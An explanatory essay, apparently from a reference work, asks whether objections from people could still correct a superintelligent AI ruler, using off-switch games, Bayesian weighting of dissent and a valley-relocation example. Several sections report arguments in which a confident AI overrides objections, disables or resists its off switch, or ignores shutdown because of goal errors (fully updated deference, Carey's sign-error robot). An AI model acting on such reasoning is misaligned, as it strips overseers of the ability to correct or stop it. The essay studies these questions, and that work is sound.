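# Whether human dissent could still correct a superintelligent ruler

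## Rule by a superintelligence and the two ways dissent can correct it

A superintelligent ruler is an AI system that far exceeds every human and human institution in ability and makes binding decisions for people. No such system exists. The idea matters to political theory because the usual case for letting people object to their rulers assumes that rulers and subjects are roughly alike in intelligence. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the main theories of legitimate power all share this assumption without stating it. Among humans, a journalist can catch a minister in a bad argument, a crowd can take a king by surprise, and even heavy propaganda leaves some people unpersuaded. It is not obvious that any of this would hold under a superintelligent ruler.

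An objection is a person's or group's expressed opposition to a decision, and dissent is such opposition in general. The corrective force of dissent is its power to improve the ruler's decisions. The question is how much of that force would remain once the governed, the people who live under those decisions, can no longer match the ruler in argument or foresight.

### What kind of ruler

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) defines machine superintelligence as general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities. Such an AI would not necessarily rule. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an oracle, which only answers questions, and a genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and pursues broad, possibly very long-range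 objectives on its own judgment.

Katja Grace (2014), summarising the book in the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*, says that the line between a genie and a sovereign is fine and that either could more or less do the other's work. They differ mainly in oversight, which Grace describes as the degree to which humans have an ongoing say in what the AI does. Someone who dislikes what a genie is doing can ask whoever commands it for a different order, but nobody commands a sovereign. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology*, an entry on a wiki about making advanced AI safe, describes a closely related type as an AI "intended to neither require nor accept further direction". Grace points out that an AI doing an ordinary office job on its own judgment would also be a sovereign, so the term does not imply government. The superintelligent ruler is a sovereign with authority over people.

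Suppose also that the ruler tries to do what is good for the governed but may be wrong about what that is. A hostile ruler would not listen to dissent, so people could at most defeat it, not correct it. Rost makes a similar assumption, arguing that there is little point in asking how to govern a system that does not even attempt to fulfil its mandate.

Grace imagines a machine that tries hard to explain itself and to do what people want, but has misunderstood their values in some respect. Describing its plan in advance might not expose the mistake, because any description of a large plan leaves most of it out, and the machine cannot tell which details to point out if it does not know where it is wrong.

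Forecasters now expect AI of roughly this ability quite soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Whether anyone would put such a system in charge is a separate question.

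### Information and leverage

Since nobody commands the ruler, an objection can change its decisions only through information or leverage. An objection provides information if the ruler learns something from it that should change its estimate of whether the decision is right. Objectors have leverage if they can act against a ruler that ignores them, for example by striking, refusing to comply, voting it out or switching it off.

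Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, defended free societies on grounds of both information and leverage. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that authoritarian planners are hostile to public criticism and so lose the feedback they need about the effects of their policies. His case for elections was mostly about leverage. He valued them because they let voters remove bad rulers regularly and without bloodshed, which voters can do without knowing how to govern. He did not think voters especially wise, and he dismissed as a myth the saying that the voice of the people is the voice of God.

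Either can easily occur without the other. A pensioner's letter may give the ruler a fact it lacked without posing any threat, while a general strike may do great damage but teach the ruler nothing if it already knew the strikers' reasons. Leverage also works regardless of who is right, since a strike against a good decision can be as damaging as a strike against a bad one. It improves decisions only if people resist the bad ones more often or harder, or if the prospect of resistance makes the ruler check its work. So leverage also requires some judgment from the governed, though much less than winning an argument does.

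### How wide the gap is

How well dissent can still correct the ruler in either way depends on the capability gap, the difference in ability between the ruler and the governed. The gap is bounded when people can still judge the ruler's work for themselves, as legislators can when they check whether a central bank has met its inflation target. The gap is radical when people can no longer judge that work.

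The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a version of each in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*. In the milder one, AI understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study, perhaps with AI's help. People would clearly be inferior but, with a lot of effort, "could still usefully weigh in on decisions". Conitzer sees little reason to expect AI to stop there, because humans appeared so recently that it would be odd if they were already near the upper limit of intelligence. Some things may also be beyond what any human can learn to understand; quantum physics, for example, is still unintuitive a century after it was first developed.

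For the radical gap, he reverses the comparison and imagines humans devoted to serving ants. A fungus is destroying the colonies, and the humans cannot explain infectious disease to the ants. In one version, the humans may take only actions that ants could recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another version, the humans try to do what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A council decides what that is. It gave up asking the ants long ago, so it interprets their behaviour, and its members disagree about how.

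An ant that objected would still have some effect on this council, but the council would see the objection only as behaviour and use its own theories to interpret it. This would leave the ant in a much weaker position than a citizen, even a badly outmatched one. The gap between people and a superintelligent ruler may also vary by subject, so that people could judge its housing policy but not understand its physics at all.

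### Three abilities that threaten dissent

Even a bounded gap might let the ruler out-argue, predict and reshape people. An earlier guide in Grace's series, *Superintelligence 8*, lists the "superpowers" that Bostrom thinks would matter most to an AI trying to take control. They include strategizing, which covers overcoming opposition, and social manipulation, which covers winning support and encouraging desired courses of action. A well-meaning ruler could have the same skills.

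A ruler's ability to out-argue its critics mainly weakens dissent as a source of information. A ruler that can win any debate will win even when it is wrong, so losing to it is not evidence that the objectors were mistaken. If they drop the objection anyway, the ruler loses whatever was sound in it. If they persist, they look unreasonable, and the ruler may discount their objection as a result. Dissent as leverage suffers less, because people can refuse to cooperate even after losing the debate, although a movement will shrink if the ruler keeps persuading its members to leave.

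A ruler's ability to predict dissent weakens both ways dissent can correct it. A ruler that knew in advance who would object, and why, could account for those objections when forming its estimate, and would then have nothing to revise when people raised them. It could also prepare for a strike before anyone called one.

A ruler that can change what people believe or want can also end an objection without answering it. People then stop supplying information or applying pressure, and from outside their silence looks the same as consent. Popper saw a human form of this danger. People never behave quite as a grand social plan requires, so he thought planners slide from building a society that fits people to trying to "mould" people to fit the society. He thought this moulding required total power, but a superintelligence might do much of it by talking to people.

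### The valley case

Suppose a ruler plans to move a valley town of 10,000 people. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the move would be good for them and a 10% chance that it would be bad. Measured in a common unit of benefit to the whole town, a good move is worth +10, a bad move −40, and staying put 0. The ruler has explained its reasons. Some residents cannot refute its arguments but still say the move would be bad for the town.

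The numbers are invented. The ruler sees a 90% chance of a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of a harm of 40, so it expects a net benefit (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = +5) and would go ahead if nobody had said anything. Making the possible harm four times the possible benefit seems a fair way to represent a change that is hard to undo, since a town's residents are hard to bring back together once they have scattered.

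The objection may be correct or mistaken, and the ruler may heed it or overrule it.

| | Ruler heeds the objection, and the town stays | Ruler overrules it, and the town moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Objection correct** (the move would be bad) | 0: the residents escape a loss of 40 | −40: the residents suffer a harm that some of them warned of |
| **Objection mistaken** (the move would be good) | 0: the residents miss a gain of 10 | +10: the residents gain, some of them against their will |

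People usually fear that a powerful ruler will overrule a correct objection, which here means a loss of 40. Heeding a mistaken objection means a loss of 10. This second error is easy to overlook because the town only misses benefits that it never had, but the loss can be large. In Conitzer's story, the ants died of a fungus that their protectors could have fought, because a rule limited the protectors to what ants could recognise.

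No fixed rule avoids both errors. Suppose the ruler faces many such decisions, some residents object every time, and its 90% estimate is accurate. If it always overrules them, it causes a loss of 40 points in one case out of ten, an average of 4 points per decision. If it always gives way, it forgoes 10 points in the other nine, an average of 9. Always giving way is therefore worse on these numbers, even though the harm is four times the benefit. To do better than always overruling, the ruler needs a way to tell which objections are correct, and the residents' failure to win the argument does not show that they are wrong.

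The table omits ways to heed an objection without cancelling the plan. The ruler could wait, ask more questions or move only the families who want to go. Popper would probably have told it to start small. He favoured reforming one institution at a time and adjusting as the effects came in, because he thought large social changes always have consequences that planners can't foresee. The table also covers only benefit and harm. A resident might agree that the move would benefit the town but object that the ruler has no right to decide it, an objection that can't be met by estimating the benefits.

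People can take three positions on such a case. One is that a well-informed ruler learns nothing from the objection, because its 90% already reflects what the residents know, including the fact that some of them would object. Another is that disagreement is evidence even when it comes from weaker reasoners, since residents may be more likely to object to a bad move than to a good one, even if they can't say why. The third is that people need the power to contest their ruler whether or not the ruler can learn from their objections, because without that power they live at its mercy, however kindly it treats them.

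## The case that a well-informed ruler learns nothing from objections

Suppose the ruler in the valley case is certain, before it announces the move, that the town's baker will object. When the baker does object, the ruler has no reason to change its estimate that the move has a 10% chance of being bad. By the ordinary rules of probability, its revised estimate is the probability that the move is bad and the baker objects, divided by the probability that the baker objects. Because the ruler was certain of the objection, that is 10% divided by 100%, or 10%.

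This holds even if the baker is the best judge of the valley alive, because the ruler took that into account when it forecast the objection. Its 10% estimate would have been lower if it had expected the baker to approve. Similarly, someone who knows that a cautious friend will advise against a new job has usually weighed that advice before phoning. The forecast does not have to be perfect. If the ruler was 99% sure of the objection, hearing it can raise the estimate from 10% to 10.1% at most, whereas the baker's silence could change it much more.

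In its strongest form, the view is that the ruler's estimate already includes whatever the objection could add. The ruler may still be wrong, and it puts its chance of doing serious harm at 10%. A simple game from AI safety research shows when that doubt is a reason to let the residents decide.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a machine would let a human switch it off. Their robot wants to do what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. It can take a proposed action without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow or veto it. The action's value to the human is U, which the human knows and the robot does not. Acting yields U and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields U if the human allows the action and 0 if the human vetoes it.

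A perfectly rational human allows the action when U is positive and vetoes it when U is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. The larger of two numbers is never less than either of them. Whatever U turns out to be, then, waiting does at least as well as acting and at least as well as switching off, so it also does at least as well on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over all the values the robot thinks U might have. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the result could be either good or bad. Even a very confident robot should wait, though it gains less by doing so.

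In the valley case, acting is worth 5. With a perfect veto, the town moves in the nine cases out of ten where the move is good and stays put in the tenth, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The extra 4 points are the expected harm that the veto prevents.

All of this gain comes from the human's knowledge of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who allows or vetoes at random, whatever the action is worth. Waiting for that human means choosing at random between acting and switching off, so its expected value can't exceed that of the better option. A town that objects to every plan is no more useful, because a ruler that always defers to it never acts. If the ruler is certain that the residents will object but remains 90% sure the move is good, deferring means cancelling a plan it expects to be worth 5.

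### Vetoes by people who make mistakes

Real people's judgment falls somewhere between perfect and random. Suppose the residents err at a rate e in both directions, vetoing that share of good moves and allowing that share of bad ones. The good moves they allow are worth 0.9 × (1 − e) × 10, or 9 − 9e. The bad moves they allow subtract 0.1 × e × 40, or 4e. Deferring is therefore worth 9 − 13e, which is more than 5 only if e is below 4/13, or about 31%.

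Most towns could probably manage that, but the limit falls quickly as the ruler becomes more confident.

| Ruler's confidence that the move is good | Value of acting | Value of a perfect veto | Deferring pays if residents' error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 31% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.4% |

Even if the residents were especially good at spotting disasters, the case for deferring to them would not be much stronger, because nearly all the harm from deferring comes from good plans that they block. If the ruler is 99% confident that a plan is good, even residents who caught every bad plan could wrongly veto only about 4% of the good ones before deferring did more harm than good.

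Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car whose only passenger is a toddler. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it knows fairly well what it should do and the child does not. The argument is that a superintelligent ruler would know better than adults in much the same way, and so would learn nothing from their objections. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation of when a machine should let a human switch it off to any belief the machine might hold and any pattern of human error.

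The limit can be even stricter when the possible harm is small. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant that is 90% sure its user will like an expensive hotel, with a benefit that could be anywhere from −10 to 90. The assistant does better by booking without asking if the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. That leaves little room for error, because people misspeak, lie, bluff and deceive themselves about what they want.

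Neth also distinguishes deferring to people, which gives them the decision, from learning from them, which leaves the ruler free to overrule their objection. Neth calls an incentive merely to listen "cold comfort". If the ruler is 99% sure that moving the town would do no harm, and the residents are wrong 20% of the time, an objection it had not foreseen would raise its estimate of the chance of harm from 1% to about 4%, and it would still move the town.

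### Fully updated deference

At 90% confidence, at least, the ruler's doubt seems to give the residents some protection. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this protection would not last, and calls the difficulty the "problem of fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and prints an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game. The argument runs as follows:

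1. Nobody can write down everything that people value. Designers therefore tell the AI to do what people value, leave it uncertain what that is, and let it treat people's behaviour as evidence.
2. When people reach for the off switch, the AI infers that its plan is bad and that they know something it does not. Letting them stop it looks better than guessing.
3. The AI has another option, however. It can stay on, find out what people know by watching or asking them, and then act on that knowledge. If it is far more capable than they are, it will expect this to go better than leaving matters to them.
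4. Eventually it has learned all that it expects to learn. It may still be unsure, but it doesn't expect any further evidence to settle the matter, so it chooses the plan with the best average result, just as it would if its goal had been fixed from the start.
5. The AI can see this coming. It therefore has a reason to resist the off switch now, while it is still learning.

The 2022 essay illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People tell it to shut down, arguing that only they know which colour that is. It asks them, they say red, and it goes ahead with red paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed that their game leaves this possibility out, because the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. If it had other sources, they say, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and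 then decide for itself.

In the valley, the ruler might interview every resident, study other towns that have moved and watch how people spend their days. Suppose it ends up 90% sure, and no study it could carry out would remove the remaining 10%. Moving the town is still worth 5, and consulting the residents again would add nothing, because the ruler has already heard whatever they had to tell it.

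If the ruler has learned what people value, it is hard to see what they lose when it ignores their objections. Deliberately keeping it uncertain about their values would make it serve them less well, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot produces less value for people when it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants.

Objections can also correct a ruler that has the right goal, by catching its mistakes in carrying out a plan. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, therefore counts an AI as "settled" only if it expects people to correct neither its goal nor its execution. A settled AI sees human intervention as pure interference. Even an AI that expects useful corrections will expect fewer as it becomes more competent, so on this argument it has less reason to listen.

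### A ruler that is too sure

All these calculations use the ruler's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose it thinks each move like the valley's has a 99% chance of being good, but 10% of them are bad, and the residents err 20% of the time. By the ruler's figures, acting is worth 9.5 and deferring about 7.8, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 5, and deferring is worth 9 − 13 × 0.2 = 6.4.

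The ruler is the better judge in this example, since it is right nine times in ten if it always moves the town, while the residents are right eight times in ten. Deferring to the residents would still have been better, because the bad moves they stop would have done four times as much harm as blocking the good ones.

A ruler that kept a record of its decisions might notice that ten in a hundred had gone badly instead of one. But if it was wrong about what counts as going badly, its records would contain the same mistake.

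Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies mistakes in a machine's description of its goal. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns its goal from a human. Carey's robot has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it count a particular large loss as a large gain. In half of the cases with the error, it ignores the human's advice and causes a loss of 50. The best result in any other case is a gain of 2, so the human loses on average whatever advice they give.

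Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If the designers force the robot to obey, a sensible human can average a gain of 0.9, but this also fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong.

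The evidence on obedience is more favourable to a well-informed ruler. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares robots that follow every order with robots that infer from the orders what a human wants and act on that. If its model of the human is correct, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and the two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. In the long run, the inferring robot follows only the orders that are right. It eventually gains most from disobeying the least rational humans, though it takes longer to learn from their orders.

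But when Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot's model left out some of the things the human cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding things the human didn't care about did much less damage. The robot became more obedient and still outperformed the blindly obedient one.

A ruler's model of welfare might include income, health and housing but leave out people's attachment to the graves near their town. The ruler couldn't use that model to explain why someone would turn down a better house to stay near the graves, so it would probably attribute the objection to sentiment or confusion. More objections of the same kind might only convince it that the residents were very confused.

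Milli and colleagues suggest a test for features missing from a robot's model. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks how often its model would have led it to follow the human's first order. If the model would often have led it to disobey, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. Carey describes a robot that would pass a test of this sort and still do harm. It can't tell a better action from a worse one, so it appears to predict the human perfectly, but once the trial is over it always takes the worse action. Until models improve, Milli and colleagues want robots to err on the side of obedience.

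### How much the argument about updating proves

A defender of uncertain machines can reply that fully updated deference is not a separate problem. If the AI is right that stopping it would make people worse off, they lose nothing when it carries on. If it is wrong, the fault lies in its starting assumptions or its reasoning, and errors in either are a problem for every approach to AI safety.

Russell argues similarly in the 2022 exchange that an AI could become certain that people want coloured paperclips only if its designers had given zero probability to everything people really want. He adds that a small error would matter much less, since an AI that delivered 99.9% of the achievable benefit would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky replies that any learning rule we can now state would end up very far from human values. The essay concludes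 that they disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

The reply seems right about where the fault lies, but people wanted an off switch as insurance against that fault. If uncertainty alone can't provide that insurance, someone still has to devise a learning procedure that would reach the right answer given unlimited evidence. Neth makes the related point that specifying the right starting probabilities about human preferences is presumably as hard as specifying the preferences themselves. Uncertainty may still be useful as a stopgap while the AI has much left to learn.

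*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve human interests, and that building one is an unsolved problem. Clark adds that current training methods optimise AI systems against fixed stand-ins for what people want, so these systems have no built-in doubt about their goal. However, according to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Nayebi has proposed a design that provably meets formal criteria for accepting correction, using a strict ranking of aims with no uncertainty about preferences.

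### When each side knows something

The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant, and a fully updated AI has learned all it can. But in most real decisions, each side knows something the other does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues analyse this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025). They still assume that the human is perfectly rational and that both sides want the same outcome.

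In one example, a user asks an AI to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI knows whether the code it has written is legacy code, for version 1.0, or modern code, for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

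If the AI always asks first, a user on version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would lose 1 point on average, and a user on version 2.0 should agree, because it would gain 2. The average score is then 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then scores +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code scores +5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where the user refuses. So even with a rational user and a helpful AI, it is sometimes best for the AI to act without asking.

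Garber and colleagues prove a result close to the view that a well-informed ruler has nothing to learn from objections. If the human knows nothing relevant that the AI lacks, or can tell the AI everything they know, there is a best policy in which the AI never defers. If instead the AI can tell the human everything it knows, there is a best policy in which it always defers. A superintelligent ruler could probably collect the residents' knowledge much more easily than they could absorb the ruler's.

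Educating the residents would not necessarily make the ruler consult them more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a user who knows only the first digit of the version number does best with an AI that always asks. If the user learns the full number, the best AI asks about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

These results assume that both sides play ideally and that one payoff measures everything they care about. Garber and colleagues warn that such a measure may leave out some of what people want, so the policy that scores best on it may not be best for them. The proof also assumes that people can pass on everything relevant they know, but the residents may know things about their lives that they can't put into words.

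### Predicting an objection and judging it

Predicting every objection perfectly would not tell a ruler which ones were right. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an AI that knows what a person will do in every situation. Watching the person further would teach it nothing, yet it still could not work out what the person wants, because behaviour depends on what people want and on how well they pursue it. Someone who wants to stay in a valley and acts sensibly will behave just like someone who wants to leave but always does the opposite of what would get them out.

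Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an AI can't work out what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. The simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as that the person has no preferences at all and just happens to behave this way. An explanation that reverses the person's wants is also about as simple as the sensible one. To choose between them, an AI needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and it can't get these from behaviour alone. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

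The valley's residents may object because the move would destroy something they value, or because they overrate whatever is familiar. Either explanation could predict the same letters, meetings and votes. The ruler's 90% therefore depends partly on an assumption about which of the residents' reactions are mistakes, and predicting those reactions correctly does not test that assumption.

Objecting doesn't resolve this difficulty, because a spoken objection is one more piece of behaviour and can't settle which explanation is correct. The ruler is right that an objection it predicted with certainty gives it no reason to revise its estimate, but that doesn't make it safe to overrule the residents. When the ruler was too sure of itself, deferring was worth 6.4 and acting only 5, and those figures would be the same if it had foreseen every objection. Deferring was better because the residents objected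 to bad moves far more often than to good ones, which can be true even when the ruler has predicted the objections and already explained them away.

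## The case that disagreement from weaker reasoners is evidence

A ruler learns nothing from an objection it was certain would come, but it could seldom be that certain. If the valley's residents are more likely to object to a bad move than to a good one, a ruler that doesn't know whether the move is bad can't be sure whether they will object. It could be sure only if it expected them to object either way. The argument that it learns nothing therefore depends on the assumption that, given everything else the ruler knows, the residents' objections are unrelated to whether the move is bad. The opposing view is that objections often do depend on whether a move is bad, even when the people objecting reason much less well than the ruler.

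### Peers, superiors and inferiors

Philosophers who study disagreement ask how people should respond when they learn that someone disagrees with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) defines a peer as someone equally likely to answer the question at hand correctly, a superior as someone more likely to, and an inferior as someone less likely to. That likelihood depends on evidence, time spent on the question and bias as well as intelligence, so the same person can be a superior on one question and an inferior on another.

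Most of the debate about disagreement is about peers. In a standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill evenly in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. On conciliatory views, both should become less confident, and on the strongest of these, the equal weight view, each should give the friend's answer as much weight as their own. On steadfast views, a person can reasonably keep their belief unchanged, perhaps because they have evidence they cannot fully share.

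The residents are not the ruler's peers, so neither view settles how the ruler should treat their disagreement. The ruler's better reasoning does not by itself justify ignoring them.

### Competent and incompetent inferiors

Priest (2015) argues in *Inferior Disagreement* that dismissing disagreement from weaker reasoners is often a mistake. A weaker reasoner may still be competent, which Priest defines as being more likely to form true beliefs about a subject than false ones. Being right in 51 of 100 slightly different situations would be enough to count as competent.

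When a superior has no opinion on a question, a competent inferior's opinion gives the superior some reason to agree, since the inferior is right more often than not. Priest argues that it would be arbitrary for this reason to vanish just because the superior had already formed an opinion. Disagreement from a competent inferior is therefore evidence against the superior's belief, and the superior should become less confident, recheck the evidence, or both.

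The exception is a disagreement that superiors can explain by their own advantage. One of Priest's characters sees at once that a fellow student has made a common mistake about "that" and "which", and can dismiss the student's opinion. A professor who has read an essay several times can't do the same when a student reports a misplaced comma on page two, because good writers miss such things and students can spot them. The professor should doubt the comma less than if a colleague had pointed it out, but should check it just as carefully, because the check takes the same work whoever reports the error.

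Knowing more in general does not explain a disagreement. Priest imagines two hockey recruiters who favour different players, one of whom has watched eight games and the other seven. Unless something unusual happened in the eighth game, the extra game doesn't explain why they disagree, and the better-informed recruiter should take the other's view seriously. Similarly, a ruler might know vastly more than the residents and still not know which part of its knowledge would change their minds.

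An inferior's opinion can even deserve more weight than a peer's. In another of Priest's cases, a philosopher tests a theory of moral excuses on several colleagues. Her sister, who is not a philosopher, then rejects it. The colleagues had much the same training as the philosopher, so the sister is more likely to have noticed something they all missed, though she may not be able to say what it is. Priest compares her evidence to that of a job interviewer whose mafia upbringing taught him to spot liars, but who can only say of a candidate, "I can just tell."

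Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2019), quantifies the value of agreement from someone who uses a different method. Three equally successful racing bettors all give a horse an 80% chance of winning. Two of them judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, so neither learns anything from the other's agreement. The third uses a mathematical system. By Mulligan's figures, learning that the third agrees should raise either of the first two bettors' confidence to 92%. By the same reasoning, a ruler that checked its plan with a thousand copies of itself might learn less than it would from one resident.

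Priest divides incompetent inferiors into two groups. Some are right or wrong at random, so their opinions are not evidence either way. Others are wrong more often than chance, usually because of a bias or a false general belief. Priest calls this second group "malicious", though they need not mean any harm. Their disagreement with a view is some evidence for it, and their agreement is evidence against it. For example, a biologist who learns that a creationist likes a new hypothesis about evolution has some reason to re-examine it. Likewise, a ruler that knew the residents usually misjudged plans like this one could be mildly reassured by their protests, and should worry if they approved.

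A critic might say that the student in the comma example is the professor's peer at spotting commas, so the example doesn't show an inferior teaching a superior. Priest replies that if we ranked people separately on every question, it would make no sense to say that history professors are better at history than their students. Whether objectors count as peers or inferiors matters little to the ruler, which needs to know how often objections of this kind, from these people, turn out to be right.

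Priest also accepts that rechecking takes time and effort. A diner who is told that the tip should be $48 instead of $47 may reasonably become less sure of the figure but go back to reading the Treaty of Versailles instead of rechecking. A superintelligent ruler could recheck most of its plans with very little effort, so it would have less justification for not doing so.

### Where people would still be competent

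Competence in Priest's sense doesn't depend on how good the superior is. Someone who is right about a subject 60% of the time does not get worse at it because a superintelligence exists. People would probably remain competent wherever they can check a result they could not have produced, for example by noticing that two parts of a plan contradict each other or that a promised clinic never opened. They may also be competent judges of how their own lives are going. They would be guessing about advanced physics, and they might do worse than chance at judging very small risks.

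The objection must also add to what the ruler already knows. Mulligan gives the example of two weather forecasters who rely entirely on the same radar data. Neither learns anything from the other's forecast, except that a difference between them may reveal that one misread the data. According to *Man and machine* (2026), an analysis of AI in court decisions, judges may notice things that an algorithm's data omit, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but tiredness and a defendant's manner can also sway them. A superintelligent ruler would presumably miss much less than these algorithms.

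The evidence from existing systems is mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk-scoring tool to help decide which reports to take further. By also using their own judgment, they cut the gap between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%, which is fairer but not necessarily more accurate. In the lie-detection experiment of *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the verdicts of a 90% accurate model were right only 76% of the time, because they overruled it too often. The same paper cites a meta-analysis which found that combining people with AI tends to help where people are better than the AI and to hurt where the AI is better.

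These results are mostly about deferring to people. A ruler that learns from objections without deferring to them can give each one as little weight as it deserves. But *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reports that people often rely too much on an algorithm when their own insights are more valuable, and too little when they are not. If so, people may stay quiet when an objection would be most useful.

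### How much an objection should count

Mulligan proposes treating other people's opinions as data and applying Bayes's law, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence. The ruler has to estimate the probability that a resident would object if the move were bad, and the probability that the resident would object if it were good. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an objection counts against the move.

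Suppose that, given everything else the ruler knows, each resident would object with probability 0.6 if the move is bad and 0.4 if it is good. The likelihood ratio is 1.5. The ruler's 90% confidence means odds of 9 to 1 that the move is good. One objection divides those odds by 1.5, which leaves 6 to 1, or about 86%. One approval multiplies them by 1.5, which gives 13.5 to 1, or about 93%.

The resident doesn't have to give any reasons. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, discuss upco, a rule for learning from people whose evidence one has not heard. It multiplies the two parties' odds. A resident who thinks there is a 40% chance that the move is good has odds of 2 to 3, and multiplying these by the ruler's 9 to 1 again gives 6 to 1. In some circumstances, this has the same effect as adding the resident's evidence to the ruler's. Mulligan objects that the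 rule works only if the two opinions are fully independent, which opinions hardly ever are.

Now suppose the ruler picks ten residents at random and asks each of them separately.

| Objections among the ten | Odds that the move is good | Ruler's confidence that it is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 519 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 20.25 to 1 | 95.3% |
| 5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 6 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 8 | 0.79 to 1 | 44% |
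| 10 | 0.16 to 1 | 13.5% |

Each of these residents is wrong 40% of the time, which is too often to justify giving any one of them a veto, since the limit at 90% confidence was about 31%. But if all ten object, the ruler should go from fairly sure that the move is good to fairly sure that it is bad.

Four objections out of ten make the ruler more confident that the move is good, because it expected about four objections to a good move and six to a bad one. Similarly, if 4,500 of the town's 10,000 residents signed a petition against the move, that would be closer to the 4,000 objectors expected for a good move than to the 6,000 expected for a bad one. The ruler learns little from a count of objections until it compares that count with the one it would expect in each case. If the residents share an error, such as a false rumour they have all heard, each further objection adds less evidence.

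The intensity of a disagreement can mislead in the same way. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) compares ways of choosing which parts of an AI's assessment a person should review. Choosing the parts where the person would probably disagree most worked less well than choosing based on both likely disagreement and how much each part helped to predict the outcome.

The calculation also shows a weakness in Priest's test of competence. Suppose a town objects to 90% of bad moves and 80% of good ones. If nine moves in ten are good, the town is right only 27% of the time, so it is incompetent by Priest's definition and its objections should, if anything, be reassuring. But because it objects to bad moves at a slightly higher rate, an objection should lower the ruler's confidence that a move is good, from 90% to about 89%. Its approval should raise that confidence, because it approves of good moves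 at twice the rate of bad ones. However often people are wrong overall, their objections are reassuring only if they object to a larger share of good moves than of bad ones.

A very confident ruler would still be hard to persuade. If it started at 99.9% confidence, ten objections out of ten would lower that to 94.5%, still above the 80% needed to make the town's move worthwhile. Twenty out of twenty would lower it to 23%. That assumes twenty independent judgments, which may be hard to get in a town where everyone talks to everyone else.

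### Objections that survive an explanation

The ruler can learn more by explaining its reasons as well as it can and seeing who still objects. If explanation usually persuades people whose objections are mistaken, an objection that remains afterward is more likely to be sound.

Suppose a resident who has objected would still object after hearing the explanation with probability 0.8 if the move is bad and 0.3 if it is good. The first objection lowered the ruler's confidence that the move is good from 90% to 86%. If the resident still objects, that confidence falls to about 69%. If the resident withdraws the objection, it rises to about 95%, above the original 90%.

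If people are merely stubborn, their persistence is weak evidence that the ruler is wrong. If they would persist with probability 0.9 when the ruler is wrong and 0.85 when it is right, their persistence would lower the ruler's confidence only from 85.7% to 85%. Someone who has never changed their mind gives the ruler no further evidence by persisting.

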